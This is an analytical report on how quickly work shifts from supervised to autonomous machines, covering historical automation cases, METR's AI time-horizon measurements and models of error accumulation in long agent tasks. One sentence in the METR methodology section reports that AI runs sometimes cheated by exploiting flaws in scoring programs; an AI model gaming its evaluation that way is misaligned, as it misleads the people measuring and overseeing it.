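Push-button elevators were working in private houses and small apartment buildings by the early 1900s, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Busy office buildings were harder to automate because somebody had to coordinate a bank of cars at rush hour. The manufacturer Otis finished an automatic traffic control system in 1925, and Time's *Goods & Services* later reported on an Otis system that the company said made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time. That later system cost only 2.5% more to install than cars with operators.

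The small price premium for automatic elevators can't have been much of an obstacle, but passengers' reluctance was. Gizmodo quotes the elevator historian Lee Gray on people who walked into a driverless car, walked straight out and went looking for the operator. It also describes the 1945 strike by New York's operators, which kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, as the turning point. The strike must have given landlords a reason to want automatic cars, but they didn't switch immediately. Most new elevators still weren't automatic in 1950, and nearly all were by 1959, according to GOBankingRates' *6 Jobs From the 1950s That Are Practically Obsolete Today*, which is a weak source for the exact years.

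*Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (Real Time 1960s, 1963) gives a union leader's figures for elevator operators in New York, which fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963. If the city's need for elevator service stayed constant and machines had replaced between 1% and 10% of operators by 1950, a logistic curve implies that automation took 10 to 18 years to go from 10% to 90%. This shift came about half a century after automatic elevators were introduced.

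According to the same report, the Empire State Building employed 100 people to run 74 elevators. Its management planned to install 58 automatic elevators between December 1963 and the end of 1965 for $2 million, dismiss 65 operators and recover the cost within five years. That required savings of about $6,000 a year for each operator dismissed. Unlike a telephone exchange, a building could convert one elevator at a time while operators ran the others.

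### Bank tellers

The first cash machine in the United States opened in September 1969 and automated one of a bank teller's several tasks, handing out money. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) recounts the economist James Bessen's finding that the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly as the machines spread. One reason was that banks opened many more branches. Bankrate adds that the suburbs were growing, which also raised demand for tellers.

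Teller employment began to fall about forty years after the first cash machine. American bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and have since dropped by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). The largest banks introduced cheque deposit by phone between 2009 and 2013. New Bearings, an unsigned site that draws on government employment data, gives 347,000 tellers in 2024, 43% below the 2006 peak. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that job postings have fallen by almost two-thirds, while employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010. Banks appear to be reducing teller numbers mostly by not replacing people who leave, so postings fall faster than employment.

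### Navigators and flight engineers

Long-haul airliners in the 1950s usually carried a navigator, who worked out the plane's position. Radio aids took over some of the navigator's work in the 1960s. The Boeing 747, which entered service in January 1970, had inertial navigation units that tracked the plane's position by measuring its acceleration, and most airlines stopped using navigators over the following decade.

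Flight engineers lasted much longer because of rules and labour contracts. From 1948, American regulators required an engineer on any airliner above 80,000 pounds, whatever equipment it had. In 1965, Douglas kept the first DC-9 just under the limit so that two pilots could fly it. Regulators then replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload. The Boeing 737 passed, but the pilots' union wanted a third person on board, and United Airlines kept one in its 737s into the early 1980s. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots were enough for the new generation of jets. Boeing had already built some 767s with an engineer's station, and rebuilt those cockpits for two pilots before delivery.

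Older aircraft kept their flight engineers because the engineer's panel was part of the cockpit, so the job disappeared gradually as airlines retired their 727s, DC-10s and early 747s. Judging roughly from when these aircraft types entered and left service, the share of jets without an engineer took 30 to 35 years to go from 10% to 90%.

### Chess

Chess is the clearest record of what happens when people check a machine that is already better than they are. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, but people could still improve on a computer's play. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov argued in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the amateurs' method of working with the machines made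 up for their weaker chess.

As chess programs improved, a player who overruled one became more likely to make the move worse. Human help probably stopped mattering in the 2010s, between 10 and 20 years after Deep Blue's win, but the exact date is unclear because the best teams of humans and programs did not regularly play the best programs.

In the break-even rule, this is a fall in d, the share of errors the reviewer catches. Chess suggests that d can stay well above zero for years after a machine overtakes the best people, because the two make different mistakes. Before it stops checking, an employer can track this by having experts judge whether staff corrections improve or worsen AI drafts. If half the corrections make the drafts worse, the reviewers are adding very little, even if they make many changes.

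### Comparing the cases

| Work | First unsupervised machine | Changeover at one site | Changeover across the occupation | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators (local calls) | 1890s; 1919 at AT&T | Minutes, after 2 to 3 years of preparation | About 30 years | Redesign of the surrounding work; small gains in small towns |
| Elevator operators | Around 1900 | About 2 years at the Empire State Building | 10 to 18 years in New York | Rush-hour control, passengers' trust |
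| Bank tellers | 1969 | No good figure | Unfinished after 55 years | Tellers' other tasks, growth in branches |
| Airline navigators | About 1970 | One aircraft at a time | Roughly 10 to 20 years | Accuracy of the equipment |
| Flight engineers | 1965 | One aircraft at a time | Roughly 30 to 35 years | Weight rule, union contracts, long-lived aircraft |
| Chess (human help for programs) | 1997 | Does not apply | Roughly 10 to 20 years from beating the champion to needing no help | How long people could still correct the machine |

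None of the occupations changed over within one or two years, the standard for a sudden switch, though the individual sites came much closer.

However, these famous cases are an unreliable sample. Writers on automation remember the elevator operator because the job disappeared. Bessen found that it was the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census that automation had eliminated, as Quartz's *automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reports. Another 32 disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. A list of completed automations therefore makes the switch look much more common than it has been. But Bessen's count is too strict a test here because it leaves out occupations like the telephone operator, where machines took over the core work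 and people kept the rest.

The choice of cases also distorts how fast automation appears to happen. Feigenbaum and Gross chose AT&T because its automation took so long, while someone warning about sudden job losses would choose New York's elevators. Historians might not study an occupation that moved from supervised to autonomous use at an unremarkable pace, such as over eight years.

Studies that cover many technologies avoid some of this. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster. That average mostly measures the wait before a technology takes hold, so it is little help in estimating how long the changeover takes. It also covers only technologies that succeeded.

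AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in technical performance. It found ten events that each moved some measure forward by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, such as the first nuclear weapons, which multiplied the energy that a kilogram of explosive could release. It also found 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The researchers started from suggestions of where jumps might have happened, so the count shows that large jumps occur but not how common they are across all technologies. They measured what machines could do, and people can take a long time to start using a capable machine, as they did with the automatic elevator.

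### Whether AI will spread at the old speed

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread slowly, partly on the basis of history and mainly the example of electricity. Factories that simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners rearranged their buildings and staff around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to learn to use AI at about the same speed, because they can do so only as fast as people and institutions change. They also doubt that people are adopting AI unusually fast. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

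The usual reply is that software doesn't require new equipment. AT&T had to put a new telephone in every home and new machinery in every exchange, whereas a firm that rents an AI model over the internet gets the next version without installing anything.

Automating with software would avoid the new handsets, rewiring and buildings that AT&T needed, which presumably accounted for much of the two to three years it spent preparing each exchange. It would also shorten the wait in small towns, because one supplier can spread the cost of a system over all its customers, as in the shared systems that Li and colleagues modelled. But AT&T also had to change its numbering and billing, retrain its customers, persuade sceptical managers and get regulators to approve new prices. Deploying an AI system that answers customers or files tax returns requires equivalents of all these steps.

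Bank tellers allow a rough comparison between automation by hardware and by software. For nearly forty years after the first cash machine, the number of tellers held up. In the 15 years or so after customers got banking apps, it fell by about 30%. Bank mergers and the pandemic may also have contributed, but the comparison gives the software argument some support. Even so, the fall was gradual rather than sudden.

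Evidence on the whole economy gives less support to the argument that software changes occupations quickly because it costs little to distribute. The economist Joel Elvery found that the mix of occupations in the United States has changed more slowly since 1970 than it did during the agricultural and industrial revolutions, according to a summary by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If low distribution costs were enough, the personal computer and the internet should have produced faster change by now. But earlier software did what programmers had specified in advance, and people had to redesign their work to suit it. An AI system that can follow a firm's existing written procedures leaves less for the firm to redesign.

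In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model economic growth under two assumptions. In the first, AI continues the pattern of past automation across American business, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth explodes, but not until around 2060 because tasks still done by people hold back the rest. The model covers total output and can't date the switch from assistant to autonomous worker in any occupation. Its estimates of which tasks firms automated in the past also come from asking ChatGPT, a method Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

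The dispute is easier to settle for one occupation at a time. A shop that wants AI to send its refund replies needs access to its order records, written refund rules and a way to handle complaints, and it could arrange these in a few months. Automating telephone operators took 30 years, which is probably far too long an estimate for work like this. Where a regulator or a union contract requires a person, as with the flight engineer, cheaper software does not speed up automation.

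## How long a task AI can finish, and how reliably

How quickly an occupation switches depends heavily on how fast AI's error rate falls, and telephone exchanges can't show that. The longest record comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs. The AI usually works several times faster, so the horizon measures how hard the work is, not how long the AI can run.

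### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's January 2026 task set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest take a person about 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks whether the result is right.

Skilled professionals attempt the tasks first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that they have about five years' experience on average, get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one engineer finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. For the 29% of tasks without valid timings, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

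The AI then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and see what happens. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human needs to do the task. The AI's ability sets α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero. At the 80% horizon it equals ln 4, because an 80% chance means odds of four to one.

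For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR put the 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The first is 5.5 times the second, or about 2.45 doublings, so β is ln 4 / 2.45, or about 0.57. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%.

| Time a human expert needs | GPT-5's success rate on the fitted curve |
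|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

People often quote only the 50% figure, which is of little use for judging whether an AI can work autonomously. Even on 25-minute tasks, GPT-5 failed one in five, and the accounting firm in the earlier example needed 98% reliability to stop checking expense reports. Models may also rank differently at 80% than at 50%. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, but OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tied for the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes.

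METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to time reliably with humans. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons because those two have grown at similar rates. Other researchers have tried to estimate the 99% horizon from models of how errors build up during a task.

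### The record since 2019

The table gives the 50% horizon of some leading models. The first two figures come from METR's original set of 170 tasks and the next six from the January 2026 set of 228.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
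| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best models | November 2026 | About a working week | – |

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People still quote that figure, but it is out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The press sometimes gives four months as the finding of the original chart, but that figure applies only to the chart's later part. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024,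 and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies would by then be using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could not keep raising that share so fast.

No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models that can finish tasks of about a working week. These figures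 are second-hand, but they fit the earlier record. Going from 5.3 hours to 40 in a year takes 2.9 doublings, or one about every four months.

Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more in the January 2026 set, and METR estimated how long the rest would take a person. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. Longer tasks should help, but each takes days of an expert's time to check, so the tests could easily fall behind the models again.

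### What the tasks leave out

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes contractors who, like a new hire or a freelancer, have no prior context for it. A horizon of eight hours therefore does not mean that AI can do a professional's working day. A bookkeeper who has done a client's monthly accounts for years might close them in one hour, while a freelancer might need four. An AI with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing this job, but its horizon is one hour when measured against the bookkeeper.

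The tasks are also much cleaner than most work. The instructions are complete, nobody has to consult a colleague, and a program can score the answer. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole. For example, code may pass every automatic test but ignore the team's conventions, so a reviewer would send it back. The lower score is the relevant one for a firm deciding whether to stop checking AI's work, because it covers the faults a reviewer would have caught.

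The November 2026 update included work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which its own researchers then scored. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although we can't tell from that how close the best ones came. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had seen earlier hints of this weakness when Claude Mythos 5 picked poor measures of success on an open-ended research task and prioritized the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) rated its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

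Most jobs include both work that can be checked right away and work that can't. A bookkeeper who reconciles a bank statement can see whether the totals match, but she can't tell right away whether she was right to warn a client about cash flow. Rapid AI progress on the first kind of work is little evidence of progress on the second. Companies have also aimed their training at work that can be checked quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and use them for reinforcement learning.

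An employer would also want to know whether an AI fails on the same tasks each time, which an average success rate doesn't show. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the AI has an even chance on every task, or that it always does half of them and never does the rest. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve.

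Whether the AI succeeds therefore depends partly on the task, and trying again often won't help. An employer who can tell which tasks the AI always gets right could stop checking those before the others, as with the routine expense reports, but it is hard to identify them in advance. If the AI succeeds at a task six times out of six, an employer can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that task is above 61%, so METR's "always" is much weaker evidence than a firm would need.

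### Checking the measurements

Several researchers have reanalysed METR's public data. METR assumed a straight-line relationship between ability and the logarithm of human time, so this needs checking. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated how difficult each task is for AI from the pattern of successes and failures alone, then compared that with human time. The straight line fitted well, with human time accounting for about four-fifths of the variation in difficulty (R² = 0.81).

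Nguyen and Fithian used all 228 tasks and let the line bend. Their curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did. It is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a half-hour software task is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This doesn't contradict *BRIDGE*, because a line can fit the whole range well and still miss a bend in one part of it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows whether the line stays straight for tasks longer than those they studied. This matters more now that the best models have horizons beyond that length.

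The human timings are another weak spot. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in these timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed a lot. If METR's timings were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because it makes the tasks look longer. This has the opposite effect to the low-context problem, which makes horizons look too long. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had put stronger people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

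An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it moves a forecast date by only a little over four months. An error in the doubling time matters more because its effect grows with every year of the forecast.

The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more than these statistical choices do. Updating the task set cut the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to the 3.6 hours in the table above. The two versions share 155 tasks, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), so their agreement on fast growth is weaker evidence than it looks. No one else has built a large set of timed software tasks to compare them with.

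### What steady growth implies about jumps

As the time horizon grows smoothly, success on tasks of any given length rises fairly quickly. Suppose the 50% horizon reached 40 hours in November 2026 and grows tenfold a year. With the slope from the GPT-5 example, success on 40-hour tasks would be 2% in November of 2024, 13% in 2025, 50% in 2026, 87% in 2027 and 98% in 2028. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 28 months for tasks of any length. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as it used to, that rise would take four and a half years.

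AI has already gone through most of this rise in reliability on shorter tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an even chance of completing one-hour software tasks in February 2025, and the same curve now puts the best models at about 95%. A worker whose typical job takes an hour could have seen AI go from unreliable to mostly right in under two years without any single release standing out. On Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, AI would reach any given threshold on whole groups of tasks at about the same time. If refund replies, appointment letters and expense claims behaved like METR's software tasks, an AI good enough for the two-minute ones would be nearly good enough for the half-hour ones.

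Some jobs consist of many short tasks. METR would count a support worker's eight-hour shift, for example, as dozens of tasks lasting a few minutes each, and AI's 50% horizon passed that length in 2023 or 2024. The worker is still needed because AI fails too often on those short tasks, the part of the curve that METR measures least.

Still, the curve gives a rough idea of how fast that failure rate might fall. Once AI succeeds most of the time, each doubling of the horizon cuts the odds of failure by a little over 40%, so at 3.6 months per doubling they halve about every 4.4 months. By the earlier formula, an occupation whose firms tolerate error rates spread over a factor of 100 goes from 10% to 90% autonomous use in 5.3 halvings, or about two years, which barely counts as sudden. This estimate is sensitive to the slope of the curve. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours at 50% and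 63 minutes at 80%, a much wider gap than GPT-5's, which gives a halving time of nearly seven months and a changeover of three years. The estimate also assumes that the curve keeps its shape up to 98% and beyond. If AI always fails a few cases in every hundred because the answer depends on information it doesn't have, failures will stop falling long before that.

Growth has been fairly predictable so far. In January 2026, before she joined METR, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A horizon of one working week in November means her forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than three months of growth at this rate.

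Extending a forecast from software to another occupation is much harder. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If only the level differs, the problem is manageable. If horizons grow tenfold a year, an occupation where AI's horizon is a hundredth of its software horizon is two years behind software, and will later change just as fast. One reason for doubt, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, is that Mertens and colleagues found the time a task takes a person to be a poor guide to AI's success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

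Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that AI's time horizon is shorter in real work than on benchmarks and is also growing more slowly there. He compared METR-style 80% horizons with what OpenAI reports about tasks inside the company, and for the same models the METR-style horizon was 33 times longer. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a constant 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about 18 months. But Naam found that the internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR-style one between June and October 2026, so the gap widened. Four months is a short period, though, and his METR-style figures are converted from scores on another index. Some of the tasks that staff give AI may also be impossible, which would lower the internal horizon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from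 the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. That result also suggests a shortfall in real work, but it doesn't show how fast the gap is changing.

If Naam is right about the rate, METR's doubling time gives dates that are too early and a changeover that is too short, even for AI research, the work most like METR's tasks. A few more months of the companies' internal figures should be enough to tell whether Naam is right. Until then, a forecaster would do better to treat METR's 3.6 months as the fastest plausible doubling time for other occupations, and to measure how long an occupation's own workers take to do a few dozen of its tasks.

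## How errors accumulate over long tasks

METR's curve shows how much success rates fall as tasks get longer, but not why. The simplest explanation is that errors compound. One bad step can spoil the result, as in the chaining model by Demirer and colleagues. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, and the steps fail independently, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Error rate per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
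|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%, but raises the score on a test of single steps only from 99% to 99.9%. This is the strongest technical argument for a sudden switch from assistant to autonomous worker, because it doesn't assume a breakthrough. AI could improve steadily, with hardly any visible change on short tests, and go from failing most long tasks to completing most of them within a few model releases.

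*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps an AI can complete at an overall success rate s, which is ln(s) / ln(p). An AI that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 of them. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles that number, so gains that look like they are shrinking on short tests can mean exponential growth in the length of tasks an AI can complete. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to make a pessimistic argument in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

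Under this formula, halving the step error about 4.4 times raises success on a task of any length from 10% to 90%. If the error halves every 3.6 months, in line with METR's latest doubling time, this takes 16 months, compared with 28 months on METR's own curve.

The formula gives much less support for a sudden end to checking. Once success is high, the failure rate on the whole task is roughly the number of steps times the step error. Cutting the step error tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, therefore cuts failures on a 100-step task about tenfold, from 9.5% to 1%. Going from the 98% reliability needed for expense reports to the 99.98% needed for tax filings takes as long on long tasks as on short ones. Extra steps only delay the date at which a task reaches a given reliability. Ten times as many steps delay it by 3.3 halvings of the step error, or about a year at the current pace.

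### How one error leads to another

The formula assumes that a mistake on one step doesn't make later mistakes more likely, and that the AI never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption. They gave AI models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

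They then rewrote the models' earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Larger models handled a long history better, but errors in it still worsened their performance. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Training teaches a language model to continue a text consistently with what came before, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

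Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For the other models, clearing the history reduced it. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini made about one in 540.

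The running total is a toy task with only one right path, and its scoring gave models no credit for noticing and fixing their own mistakes. In real work, recovery can matter as much as accuracy. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten before they do any damage. It completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which errors contaminate the work until the agent either recovers or fails. In that model, whether the agent completes a long task depends mainly on how often it detects its errors and recovers.

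The evidence on whether agents recover from their errors is mixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors, though some of those runs may have been on harder tasks. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in which agents must survive in a simulated world, almost all agents eventually recovered from errors that the environment pointed out, such as a rejected building site. They did much worse at remembering details when nothing signalled a mistake. An agent processing insurance claims would get a clear signal if it typed a date in the wrong format, but none if it misread the policy.

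### Measuring the extra failures

A low success rate on long tasks doesn't by itself show that agents get worse as they go. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, illustrate this with an invented agent that makes four repairs. If it succeeds at each repair 80% of the time when each is tested separately, compounding alone predicts a 41% chance of completing all four. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something besides compounding is lowering its success rate. They define the horizon residual as the natural logarithm of predicted success divided by actual success, which here is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.4. A residual of zero means that compounding explains the whole drop in success.

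The remaining gap may arise because long tasks contain harder steps, because the agent's growing record distracts it, or because its earlier edits damaged the work. Telling these causes apart requires an experiment that changes one at a time.

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this for software repair in *ChainSWE*. They collected 304 real bugs in 100 chains, where later bugs involved the same code as earlier ones. On average across seven models, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers put the code into a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier edits. In one chain, an agent needlessly rewrote three files, and a later fix that depended on two of them failed all eight of its tests.

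The share of chains in which agents fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. The chains average three bugs, and 58.9% cubed is about 20%, so compounding predicts the clean-start result almost exactly. The horizon residual is only ln(20/17), or 0.16, so most of the extra failures must have happened in chains where the agent had also failed at something else. These failures matter little to an employer who needs the whole job done correctly, because the job had already failed, but they matter much more to one who keeps an agent working on the same accounts or software for years.

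*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer sequences by splitting the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a working piece of new functionality. Agents scored above 80% when they did each milestone separately, starting from correct code, but at most 38% when they did them in sequence. These scores combine how many new features work with how many old ones the agent broke, so they are not completion rates. No agent fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones in sequence. Agents added new features at a steady rate but kept breaking old ones, and the unrepaired damage eventually stalled the project. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and METR's time horizons have grown severalfold since.

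Some agents do better than the formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of requests to other software, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of single tasks. At that rate, the formula predicts it would complete 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final result and the essential earlier steps. An employer would often grade the same way, since a mistake that doesn't affect the result does no harm.

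The largest of these studies, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), ran ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) on 396 tasks in web research and document processing as well as software, for 23,392 attempts in all. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. Scores that give partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, so a forecaster who used a single average for all work would misjudge both.

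Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than compounding predicts because an agent tends not to recover once it goes wrong. They cite one model, GLM-4.5 Air, which stopped before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of short attempts and 25% of very long ones. But an agent that fails at the start has had little time to accumulate errors, so the longer tasks may instead have had harder beginnings.

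### Half-lives and falling hazard rates

Task length is hard to measure in steps because people disagree about what counts as one. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured it in human working time instead. He applied the hazard rate, which statisticians use to study how long patients or machines survive. For an AI, this is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that each AI has a constant hazard rate per minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying.

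The 50% time horizon is then a half-life. An AI with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of one quarter to be within the margin of error.

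METR's human testers did not fit this pattern. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate would give them a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, or eight half-lives. (Ord gives 6%, but that doesn't follow from his formula.) The testers actually succeeded on more than 20% at that length. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the average might mix strong and weak testers.

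Gus Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change during a task:

success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here t is the time a person needs, λ sets the overall scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard rate rises during the task if κ is above 1, stays constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AI models. Newer models had much lower hazard rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

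Ord changed his view because of these results. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts that κ is below 1 for every model and puts the typical value at about 0.6. This means the hazard rate falls during a task, so AI is more reliable than he had thought on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and less reliable on shorter ones. The shorter tasks matter more to an employer who wants to stop checking the AI's work.

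The table shows the size of the effect for an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, like the best models in November 2026. It also includes METR's log-logistic curve with two slopes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 98% |
| Log-logistic, with GPT-5's slope | 7 hours | 9 minutes | 95% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 93% |
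| Log-logistic, with Claude Opus 4.5's slope | 4 hours | 1 minute | 90% |

The Opus slope comes from METR's first measurement of that model. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports that measurement, including an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The curve was unusually flat because the model did relatively well on the longer tasks.

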